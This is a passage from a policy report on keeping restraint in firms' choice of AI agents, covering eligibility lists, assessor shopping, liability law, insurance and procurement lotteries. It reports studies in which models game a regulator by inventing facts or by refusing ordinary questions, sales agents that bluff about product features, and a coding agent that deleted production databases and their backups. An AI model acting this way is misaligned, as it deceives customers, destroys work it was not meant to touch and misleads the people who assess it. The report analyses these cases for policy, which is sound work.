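Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in the essay, asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies could begin their safety work without waiting for an exemption or new legislation, according to the version of Huamani's report in the Los Angeles Times (2026). Both could be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing information about model vulnerabilities to sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which US agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Discussing release dates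 or the pace of development is much riskier.

By October, the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, rather than just a narrow waiver, that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

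Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question in November 2026 also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers anonymously and gave no counts, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view was.

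Guidance would fill a gap. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors shortly before the last change of administration (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026) and were still working on new ones in July 2026. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* raises the possibility that the White House accord could serve as a waiver, because it commits the signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards. But guidance governs only what the agencies choose to prosecute, so private plaintiffs, like the four subscribers, could still sue.

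Antitrust law also makes standards harder to enforce. King and Lenox mention it as one reason Responsible Care had such weak penalties. If the ten accounting firms refused to deal with any competitor that used the top performer, a court might treat the refusal as an illegal boycott. Yet restraint reaches a critical mass in that example only because restrained firms favour one another.

The firms would run less risk if an independent body wrote the standard, any firm could join, and each decided for itself whether to adopt it. They should avoid discussing prices or launch dates in the process. Insurers and large customers, each acting separately, could impose the penalties. Such a standard could probably ban agents that make up product features, but a rule against deploying the best of the honest agents would be much harder to defend.

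## Regulatory eligibility lists

Competitors who agree among themselves not to use an agent risk an antitrust lawsuit, but a government can ban it. An *eligibility list* is an official list of the agents that firms or public bodies may deploy or buy for a given use. The list keeps rivals from gaining an advantage by deploying a barred agent, but firms still compete as before when choosing among the listed agents.

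### What a list can fix

A typical list works in four steps.

1. An authority sets requirements for a particular use, such as selling software to the public.
2. The authority, or a laboratory it recognises, tests the agents that vendors submit.
3. The authority lists the agents that pass and bars all others from that use.
4. It rechecks the listed agents and removes any that no longer qualify.

Suppose an authority tests the twenty sales agents for inventing product features, and eight fail. If bluffing raised those eight agents' scores by one standard deviation, a firm that refused them on its own would be about 0.87 standard deviations behind a rival that took the top performer. An eligibility list closes that gap by barring the eight agents for every firm. A voluntary standard can do the same, but only while its members comply.

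As with a standard, firms will still compete over the agents that remain. The top scorer among the twelve has an expected score of 1.63. A firm that chose at random from the best five would give up 0.75 standard deviations, so competition will push it towards the top scorer.

The list therefore protects restraint only if it excludes the agents that cause the harm. Suppose ten of the twenty agents bluff, but the authority tests only data security. If security is unrelated to bluffing, about six of the twelve listed agents will bluff. A firm that refuses those six will be about 1.06 standard deviations behind a rival that doesn't, almost the same as the 1.05 it faced with no list.

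A firm could also get round the list by instructing an honest agent to bluff, so the authority would have to test agents as deployed.

### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services, including AI services, for the US government. Its rules bind federal agencies. Under a preview of the 2026 rules (FedRAMP, 2026), an agency must authorise a cloud service before using it, and must base that decision on the existing FedRAMP file if the service is certified. Private companies can generally buy what they like, but ProPublica reported that the Pentagon requires its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards.

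According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now grants "certifications" in four classes, based on how much security a service provides. Independent assessors examine the service, and its provider must report every quarter on changes, vulnerabilities and incidents. The new rules have applied since July 2026 to new certifications under a route called 20x. They become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, with some grace periods, and FedRAMP will stop accepting applications under the older route on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

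All this concerns how well a service protects government data, so an agent that invents product features could pass. The preview rules also forbid an agency to add its own security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. An agency can still reject the top scorer, but the rules may prevent it from imposing stricter security tests as a precaution.

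Under FedRAMP's old rules, in *Significant Changes*, a provider needed an agency's review and approval to add a model to an AI service the agency already used. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) lets the provider add the model first and notify agencies within ten business days of finishing, as long as the change doesn't expose government data to new services. An agency could therefore use a new model for two weeks before learning about it. A new AI capability that affects the data differently, for example by training on it, requires 30 business days' notice.

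Federal agencies don't compete with one another for customers, so FedRAMP can't show whether an eligibility list would preserve restraint in a market. It is better evidence of how such a list can go wrong.

### China's register

China requires providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to file with local cyberspace authorities. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that 796 services had completed the process by the end of February 2026. Applications that call a filed model need only register locally, and 481 had done so. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists another 72 services and 49 applications for March and April. Live products must display their model's name and their filing or registration number.

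The test mostly concerns the content of a model's answers. Under technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks, including banned political content, discrimination and commercial misconduct. At least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. After an important update, the provider must do a new safety assessment itself.

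A list of more than 860 services is long enough that it will rarely stop a buyer from choosing a top performer. Enforcement has also lagged behind the market. According to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's AI newsletter, the first phase of a government campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026, many times the number of filed services.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

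The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show, through a *conformity assessment*, that their systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these obligations until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

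The stand-alone category covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants would fall under it, but one that sells accounting software normally would not. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces, binds any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

Most providers of stand-alone systems will assess themselves. Biometric systems need an outside assessor (a "notified body") if there are no official technical standards or the provider hasn't fully applied them. A provision quoted by Mishcon de Reya lets the European Commission extend outside assessment to other uses after considering how well self-assessment works. A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes it planned for in the original assessment don't count, so a provider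 that anticipates its model updates may be able to make them without a new assessment.

### Shopping for a lenient assessor

In the late twentieth century, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using credit ratings as benchmarks for which investments were eligible. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system went wrong. Issuers of securities came to pay for the ratings, instead of the investors who relied on them. An issuer could get ratings from several agencies and publish only the best, a practice known as *rating shopping*. Agencies also had a reason to adjust their ratings to please issuers.

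*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that new corporate bonds were more likely to have ratings from agencies that tended to favour the issuer. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. Investors demanded higher returns on these bonds to offset the bias. An eligibility list leaves less room for such a correction, because an agent that barely passed a lenient test is as legal to deploy as any other on the list.

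In 2013 the EU began requiring at least two ratings for securities backed by pools of loans. Karimov and colleagues examined 12,469 slices of such securities, issued between 1998 and 2018. After the reforms, prices no longer suggested that investors worried about agencies adjusting ratings to please issuers, but there were still signs that issuers shopped around for the most favorable ratings. The study can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the 2008 crisis.

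A second test may not be enough if vendors can choose which results to report. Suppose an agent that ought to fail has a 20 per cent chance of passing at any one laboratory. If its vendor can try five laboratories and report only the best result, the agent has a 67 per cent chance of being listed. If listing requires two passes, the chance is still 26 per cent. If the vendor had to name two laboratories in advance and accept their results, the chance would be only 4 per cent.

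AI vendors have similar opportunities to choose their assessors. The AI Act, as published on activeMind.legal, generally lets a provider that needs an outside assessment choose any notified body. Cloud companies hire and pay the assessors who examine them for FedRAMP. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed to assess one of its products properly. One of the firms, Kratos, denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet. An authority could reduce the problem by assigning the assessor itself, or by requiring laboratories to report every failed test.

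### Tuning an agent to the test

Even if the vendor can't choose its assessor, it can train its agent to pass the assessment. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to earn high scores from a program that stood in for a regulator. They used two stronger scoring programs as proxies for true quality. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in the regulator's score had no matching gain in quality.

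The models learned different tricks for different regulators. One regulator rewarded confident detail, and the models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100 per cent of tests. Another rewarded signs of diligence, and the models trained on it left 67 to 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. China's 5 per cent limit on unnecessary refusals guards against the second trick.

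Training the regulator on more data reduced illusory gains. When Wang and colleagues chose the highest-scoring of 64 answers, 42 per cent of the gain was illusory with a regulator trained on 5,000 comparisons, and 17 per cent with one trained on 80,000. An authority that tests agents with an AI evaluator should also check whether the evaluator favours models built on the same base as itself. The scoring programs rated such models' answers about 0.1 standard deviations too high, which could decide a close case.

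Wang and colleagues then audited some of the answers during training. An audited answer received its true quality score, minus a fine if the regulator had overrated it by too much. Without audits, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6 per cent of the time. Auditing 2 per cent of answers with a heavy fine raised this only slightly, to 67.2 per cent. Auditing 20 per cent with a fine one-tenth as large raised it to 71.4 per cent, although the expected fine was the same.

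Targeted audits checked any answer that the regulator scored much higher than a second scoring program did. A known threshold can lead to *bunching*, where cases cluster just on the safe side, as taxpayers do around the points where tax rates change. There were 3.7 per cent more answers than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1 per cent under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points. The share of answers audited rose from the planned 5 per cent to 8.2 per cent, so the models didn't escape audits on a large scale.

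Random audits improved quality about as much per audit as targeted ones, and their cost stayed fixed. This supports using frequent random checks for an eligibility list, with inspectors posing as customers and modest penalties. The evidence is indirect because the audited models had only one to two billion parameters and faced audits throughout training, while a vendor might face a few audits a year.

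Bunching would also leave a restrained firm at a small disadvantage. If the authority tolerates invented features in 2 per cent of conversations, and the inventions win sales, vendors have a reason to build agents that stay just under 2 per cent. A firm that tolerates none would again have to refuse some of the agents that make the most sales.

### Delay and entrenchment

New products usually waited 12 to 18 months and significant changes 4 to 12 months, according to a statement quoted by FedRAMP (2025). The record on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, rose thirteen times in 2025, so a list that slow would always be well behind the best agents. Other lists are faster, and filing in Beijing now takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). FedRAMP has sped up updates by dropping prior approval,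 but as a result the model an agency is using may not be the one the assessors examined.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because technical standards and national assessment systems weren't ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to a recital published by the Council of the EU. Until December 2027, these rules won't help a European firm that wants to avoid a harmful hiring agent compete with a rival that uses one.

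Slow reviews can favour large suppliers, as happened with GCC High, Microsoft's cloud service for sensitive government data. ProPublica found that FedRAMP reviewed it for almost five years, while agencies were allowed to deploy it. Reviewers still reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but FedRAMP authorised it in December 2024, largely because so many agencies already depended on it. Microsoft says its authorised products meet the requirements. An authority that discovered Agent 7's lies after nine of the ten accounting firms had adopted it would face similar pressure.

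Fixed costs also favour large suppliers. If getting listed costs $500,000, that is 0.5 per cent of a year's revenue for a vendor with $100 million in annual revenue, but half for one with $1 million. The AI Act eases some requirements for smaller companies, but it also helps established vendors by largely exempting high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, until their design changes significantly.

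### Rivals abroad and shared failures

All listed firms in a country face the same delay, but their foreign rivals may not. The AI Act applies to foreign vendors that sell into the EU, but it can't stop a foreign company from using a barred agent to win customers in Asia.

This disadvantage depends on which agents the list bars, and it is larger when they are agents that win by misconduct. Under the earlier assumptions of a correlation of 0.7 and a contest sensitivity of 10, a firm limited to the other twelve agents would get about 46 per cent of a foreign market against one unrestricted rival if the eight barred agents are no better or worse than the rest. It would get about 37 per cent if the eight are bluffers whose scores are one standard deviation higher and translate into sales as other agents' scores do.

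A short list can also make many users fail together, a form of algorithmic monoculture. If one agent has a hidden fault and users are spread evenly over the list, the fault affects one user in twelve when the list has twelve agents, and one in three when it has three. But if everyone chooses the top-scoring agent, the fault affects everyone or no one, however long the list is.

FedRAMP is meant to let agencies reuse a single security review, so a flaw the reviewers miss can affect every agency that relies on their review. FedRAMP had already authorised GCC, a cheaper version of GCC High, when Chinese state hackers broke into it in 2023 and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials.

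Shared assessment methods can have the same effect even when the products differ. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that more than 80 per cent of the slices of pooled-loan securities they studied had ratings from two or three agencies, so rating shopping can't fully explain why those ratings failed. They mainly blame statistical models that didn't allow for many loans defaulting at once. If every laboratory used the same test questions for sales agents, requiring a pass from a second laboratory would add little protection.

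### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a variant that gives certified agents a right of access without banning the others. It concerns agents that act inside a person's account on somebody else's platform. For example, the accounting firm's software might include an agent that logs in to a customer's bank account to collect records. The bank may want to block the agent for security reasons, or because the bank sells a competing product.

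Vendors will invest too little in agents that depend on a platform if it can refuse any agent, because it could block them or demand payment once the work is done. If customers can send any agent, vendors will invest too little in safety, because the platform and other people bear part of the harm. Under certified delegation, the platform can't turn away a certified agent merely because it is automated, but may refuse an uncertified one. To be certified, an agent must have the customer's explicit permission, which the customer can withdraw at any time. It must also keep records that others can audit, limit the data it collects and respect the platform's limits on traffic.

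Zhang and Xu's simulations favour certification over both platform control and user control, but they are illustrative and not estimated from real disputes. Zhang and Xu find that the best arrangement depends on the setting, with platform control more attractive when the main concern is privacy or system security, and user control more attractive when most of the value comes from the customer's and the vendor's investments.

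Certification would reward a restrained principal. In the first version of the ten-firm example, a firm gains 7 a year by switching to the top performer. If the top performer can't get certified, and guaranteed access to banks is worth more than 7 a year, the firm does better by staying with a certified agent. But banks remain free to admit the uncertified agent, perhaps because its vendor pays them, and the reward then disappears. If the top performer is certified, the firm has no commercial reason to choose another agent.

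## Liability rules

An eligibility list still leaves firms competing to deploy the top scorer among the agents on it. Liability law can influence which agent a firm chooses, without barring any, by making the firm pay for the harm its agent causes. This can include harm from conduct that no regulator thought to test for. A firm that expects to pay enough will pass over a dangerous top scorer because deploying it would be less profitable.

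### When liability makes restraint pay

Restraint is the more profitable choice if

*s* × *H* > *G*,

where *G* is the extra profit from deploying the top performer, *H* is the extra harm the firm should expect from it, and *s* is the share of that harm the firm will have to pay for.

Suppose the top-performing agent would earn the accounting firm an extra $200,000 a year but add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $30 million harm, perhaps by leaking customers' bank details. The extra expected harm is $300,000 a year, so the firm will pass up that agent only if it expects to pay for more than two-thirds of that harm.

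The share can easily be lower than that. If victims sue over 80 per cent of the harm and win 80 per cent of the time, the firm pays for only 64 per cent and does better by choosing the top performer. Courts could restore the full incentive by multiplying damages by about 1.56.

Multiplying damages doesn't help if the firm can't pay them, a weakness Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the firm in the example has only $10 million to lose, the top performer adds $100,000 to its expected payments, which is half the extra profit. Liability deters only firms with more than $20 million to lose. A large firm might therefore forgo the top performer and lose customers to a small one that has less to fear from a lawsuit.

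The extra profit also depends on contest sensitivity. With two equal firms, a 5 per cent performance gap and a sensitivity of 10, a firm that switches to the better agent gains about 12.5 percentage points of market share, whether or not its rival has switched. If the market yields $1.6 million a year in profit, that gain is worth $200,000 a year. Full liability would then keep both firms restrained, and neither would lose market share.

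At a sensitivity of 50, the same switch is worth about $686,000 to the firm, so even full liability does not deter it. In this example, all of that money comes from the rival, so society gains nothing to offset the harm. Under liability rules, a firm pays for its victims' losses but not for the business it takes from competitors.

Liability has one advantage over penalties aimed at the agents themselves, because it only has to influence the people who choose the agents. In the simulated meme market, penalties on the agents did little to deter them.

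### Strict liability and negligence

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful the firm was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell compared the two in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). When only the injurer can prevent accidents, both rules can produce the right amount of care, but only strict liability gives a careful firm a reason to limit how much it uses a risky product, because under negligence that firm pays nothing.

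Suppose the restrained choice of agent carries a 2 per cent yearly chance of the $30 million harm and the top performer a 3 per cent chance. Suppose too that a court applying negligence would consider the restrained choice careful and the choice of the top performer careless. The table shows what the firm should expect to pay each year under each rule.

| Rule and firm | Restrained choice | Top performer | Difference |
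|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, firm can pay in full | $600,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| Strict liability, firm has $10 million | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Negligence, firm can pay in full | $0 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Negligence, firm has $10 million | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The top performer's extra profit is $200,000, so negligence deters the firm with $10 million while strict liability doesn't. Under negligence, a firm that chooses carefully avoids the entire payment, not only the part added by the riskier agent. Negligence deters any firm with more than about $6.7 million to lose. It loses this advantage over strict liability if the court makes a careless firm pay only for harm that the safer agent would have prevented, because the expected payment of the firm with $10 million then falls back to $100,000.

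The bigger problem with negligence is that the court must know which choice was careful. That may be easy if the firm had read transcripts in which Agent 7 promised a tax module that didn't exist, but it is much harder if the firm only suspected that the top scorer was gaming the trial. A judge would then have to decide whether drawing from the best five agents was more prudent than taking the top scorer, and the answer depends on how common gaming is, which nobody has measured well.

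Strict liability leaves that judgement to the firm, which knows more about its agents than a court does. But it is expensive even for a firm that chooses its agents well. The restrained firm in the table pays $600,000 a year, which puts it at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that face a milder rule.

### When everyone else deploys the top scorer

Negligence law could even penalize restraint, because courts often look at what other firms in an industry do when they decide what reasonable care requires. If nine out of ten accounting firms deploy the top-scoring AI agent, the tenth may have to explain why it didn't.

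Suppose the tenth firm's agent harms a customer, whose lawyer discovers that the firm tested a higher-scoring agent but chose a different one by lot. The records that prove to an auditor that the draw was honest also prove to a court that the firm passed over the higher scorer. If courts treat choosing the top scorer as normal care and find the draw careless in half of such cases, the restrained firm should expect to pay $300,000 a year. Its rivals pay nothing, although their agent causes harm more often. Including lost profit, restraint costs the firm $500,000 a year.

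American courts generally treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, not as its definition. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports that would have warned them. Few tugs had such radios, but the court still held the owner liable, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a firm can be careless in deploying an AI agent that nearly all its rivals also deploy, and a firm that chooses differently isn't careless for that reason alone.

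Custom has traditionally carried more weight in medicine, where courts have judged doctors largely by what other doctors do. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law may eventually require doctors to rely on machine diagnosis once it becomes more accurate than their own. A hospital that passed over the most accurate system could then face liability.

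The danger also depends on what the score measures. A customer harmed by bad tax advice can complain that the firm rejected the agent with the most accurate tax calculations. Rejecting the agent that closed the most sales would matter much less, because an agent that was better at selling wouldn't have prevented the harm.

Process-based selection is probably the easiest form of restraint to defend, because the firm can show the jury a reason for rejecting the top scorer that it wrote down before the harm occurred. A satisficing firm can at least show that its agent met a sensible threshold. Randomised selection may be just as prudent, but a random choice is hard to justify to an injured customer.

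### Whether the deployer or the developer pays

So far the accounting firm has paid for the harm, but the law could instead make the agent's developer pay. The firm then holds back only if the developer passes on the cost. If the developer expects to pay $300,000 a year for each customer and adds that to the agent's price, the firm's $200,000 gain becomes a $100,000 loss, just as if the firm were liable.

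But a developer might spread the cost over all its products, so the dangerous agent would still be cheap. The developer might also be unable to pay, since a single fault in an agent used by 100 firms could harm the customers of all 100 at once and cost $3 billion.

Developer liability has the advantage of influencing the people who train the agent. If it leads them to make the best-performing agent safer or more expensive, the change affects every firm that might buy that agent, so a restrained firm has less to fear from less scrupulous rivals. Deployer liability matters because deployers choose the agent and write its instructions. If developers paid all the damages, a firm could tell an honest agent to bluff without paying for the harm that resulted.

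### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it explicitly treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one.

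A firm that only uses another company's agent is not liable under the directive. A firm counts as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name, develops one for its own use, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. The directive therefore encourages restraint mainly among developers and firms that build an agent into a product they sell.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for property used only for professional purposes or for data used professionally. It would not cover a business that paid for the phantom tax module. It would also not cover the leaked bank details in the example, because a leak doesn't destroy or corrupt the data, though data-protection law might apply.

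The directive makes it easier for victims to win claims for the harms it does cover, which increases *s*. Once a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

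Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. This protects a firm that sells an agent other than the top performer, but national negligence law still applies, so the custom problem remains. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which helps developers of agents that game tests. Member states may remove this defence in some cases.

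The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) is narrower. It bars anyone sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026. It creates no new duty of care, and a firm can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that the developer was more to blame.

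The United States still had no federal AI law in mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the most relevant bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), in September 2025. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) shows no progress beyond committee.

The bill combines fault-based and strict liability. A developer would pay for harm from careless design or inadequate warnings, and would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken every possible care. A victim claiming careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This requirement emphasizes safety over common industry practice. The bill also covers financial and reputational harm, so it would count more of the damage from a dishonest sales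 agent than the EU directive does.

But the bill would give most deployers little reason for restraint. A deployer would be liable only if it substantially modified the agent, intentionally misused it, or had to stand in for a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. An accounting firm that used Agent 7 as its solvent American developer intended could get a lawsuit dismissed. The stand-in rule would at least discourage firms from buying a top-performing agent from a developer that couldn't pay damages.

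Graham's (2026) *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a second bill, on hacking, by 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that it would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to add reasonable safeguards. A court would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, so industry custom could matter here too.

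Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Other proposals are still drafts. Representative Lori Trahan's would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's would treat deployers much as the AI LEAD Act does (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and the bills they are preparing address company liability, among other subjects (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

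### What insurers exclude and price

Insurance can strengthen or cancel the effect of liability. If a policy covers the whole $30 million and costs the same whichever agent the firm deploys, the firm pays nothing extra for choosing the dangerous one. If the insurer charges for the expected harm, the premium is $600,000 with the restrained choice and $900,000 with the top performer. The $300,000 difference is enough to get the firm to make the restrained choice, even if it has only $10 million to lose.

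But a firm that poor has little reason to buy such a policy. Without insurance it should expect to pay only $200,000 or $300,000 a year, because its victims bear the rest. So unless the law or large customers require such firms to buy enough insurance, it won't solve the problem that they can't pay for all the harm they cause.

Insurers would also have to know which agents are dangerous, but for now many are limiting their exposure instead. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three standard clauses that American insurers can add to general business liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes only injury and damage from products and completed work.

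Some exclusions go further. The insurer WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but said it had no immediate plans to do so. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

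Other insurers cover AI but set separate limits or prices for it. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes lower limits for AI claims, special conditions and separate AI endorsements. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover some losses involving AI, but that a firm with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

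Cyber insurance policies are usually written for unauthorised intrusions, so they may not pay at all when a firm's own agent causes the damage using valid access. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent at PocketOS used a valid access token to delete production databases and their backups in nine seconds. A firm may therefore have less protection the more freedom it gives its agent.

An exclusion returns the risk to the firm, which strengthens the case for restraint if the firm has a lot to lose. It has little influence on a firm with few assets, and it leaves that firm's victims with less compensation.

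Insurers worry most about one fault producing thousands of claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not a failure in a model that many companies share. Some insurers therefore exclude failures that hit many customers together. These exclusions give a firm a commercial reason to avoid the agent everyone else uses, because its losses are more likely to remain insurable if its own agent runs on a different underlying model.

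### Harms that all firms share

Liability is weakest when many firms together cause a single large loss. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models such a loss. Each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for productive work and diverts the rest to something that raises its own score, such as passing tests without doing the job properly. If all the agents together divert *X*, the chance of a common loss is

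1 − *e*^(−*ξX*),

where *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss destroys a fixed share of everybody's income.

Each owner knows the loss may happen but is too small to affect its probability noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution and installs too much capacity. Each firm in the ten-firm example similarly ignored the harm its switch did to the others. When all owners expand, wages rise, which makes productive work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The greater risk of a loss then further reduces the expected return on productive work, while the agents' test scores keep their value.

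Pinter proves that in a one-sector economy, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off if agents divert some capacity and the feedback between risk and diversion isn't too strong. In a numerical illustration, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 and is worth that much to its owner, but only 0.141 to society. The best level of capacity is about 14 per cent below the market level.

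The result can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose a final product combines software with devices, and the software agents divert much of their capacity. If device makers install more capacity, software becomes scarce relative to devices and its price rises, which draws software agents back to productive work. Cutting capacity in the device sector could therefore increase total diversion.

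In Pinter's main example, agents divert 61 per cent of capacity in one sector and 0.25 per cent in the other. A small charge on capacity in the first sector raises welfare, while a charge on the second lowers it. An equal charge on both raises welfare in this example and in all 27 variations that Pinter tried. The separate charges no longer have opposite effects if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

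Pinter's model concerns how much capacity firms install, not which agent they choose, and it has no liability rule, so applying it to liability is an inference. But the same difficulty applies to liability too. Suppose 100 firms each consider using a top-performing agent that adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a common $3 billion loss. Each firm's choice adds $300,000 to the expected harm, as before. If a court divided the loss equally among them, each firm would bear only $3,000 of the expected harm it added, far less than the $200,000 it would gain. Making every firm liable for the full amount wouldn't help much, because none could pay $3 billion.

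Charging firms in advance avoids both problems. If every firm had to pay $300,000 a year to deploy the top performer, none would have a reason to choose it, and nobody would need to prove after a disaster whose agent had caused it. But the authority would need a good estimate of the risk, and the two-sector result suggests it should be wary of charging only one industry.

Pinter also considers owners who pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make diversion less attractive to their agents. Such checks are closer to process-based selection than a cut in capacity is. More checking does not always help, because when every firm does it, wages rise and productive work becomes less profitable. But moving a little money from capacity to checking makes people better off. If that result carries over to the choice of agents, a liability rule would do more good by leading firms to inspect their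 agents more closely than by raising the cost of using them.

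## Coordinated procurement rules

Liability makes a dangerous agent more expensive, but each buyer can still choose it. Under a coordinated procurement rule, buyers agree on a *selection rule* for choosing among the agents that pass an eligibility list.

### Draws, weights and share limits

The buyers could agree to draw at random from the agents that pass. If twelve of the twenty sales agents pass, and passing is unrelated to score, drawing from all twelve lowers the expected score more than twice as much as drawing from the best five.

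With a pass mark, a tiny difference in score can decide the outcome for an agent close to it. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) tested existing lottery designs on reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, and found that changing a single review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose that the chance of selection rise linearly with the score, between a floor of zero and a ceiling of one.

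Suppose five agents close 31, 30, 29, 28 and 24 per cent of their conversations. With a pass mark of 29, the first three each have a one-in-three chance of being chosen and the other two have none. One more point would raise the fourth agent's chance from zero to 25 per cent. If a one-point lead over another agent is instead worth ten percentage points, their chances are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 per cent, and one more point would raise the fourth agent's chance only from 10 to 17.5 per cent.

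Buyers could also cap the weight they give to the score and use inspection for the rest. In the earlier example, where scores correlate with true value at 0.7 and inspectors' ratings at 0.5, the best combination gives the score about two-thirds of the weight and has a correlation of 0.75. A cap of one-half lowers this only to 0.73, which is still better than the score alone. A cap of 30 per cent lowers it to 0.66. A moderate cap therefore loses little accuracy and halves what a vendor gains from gaming the trial.

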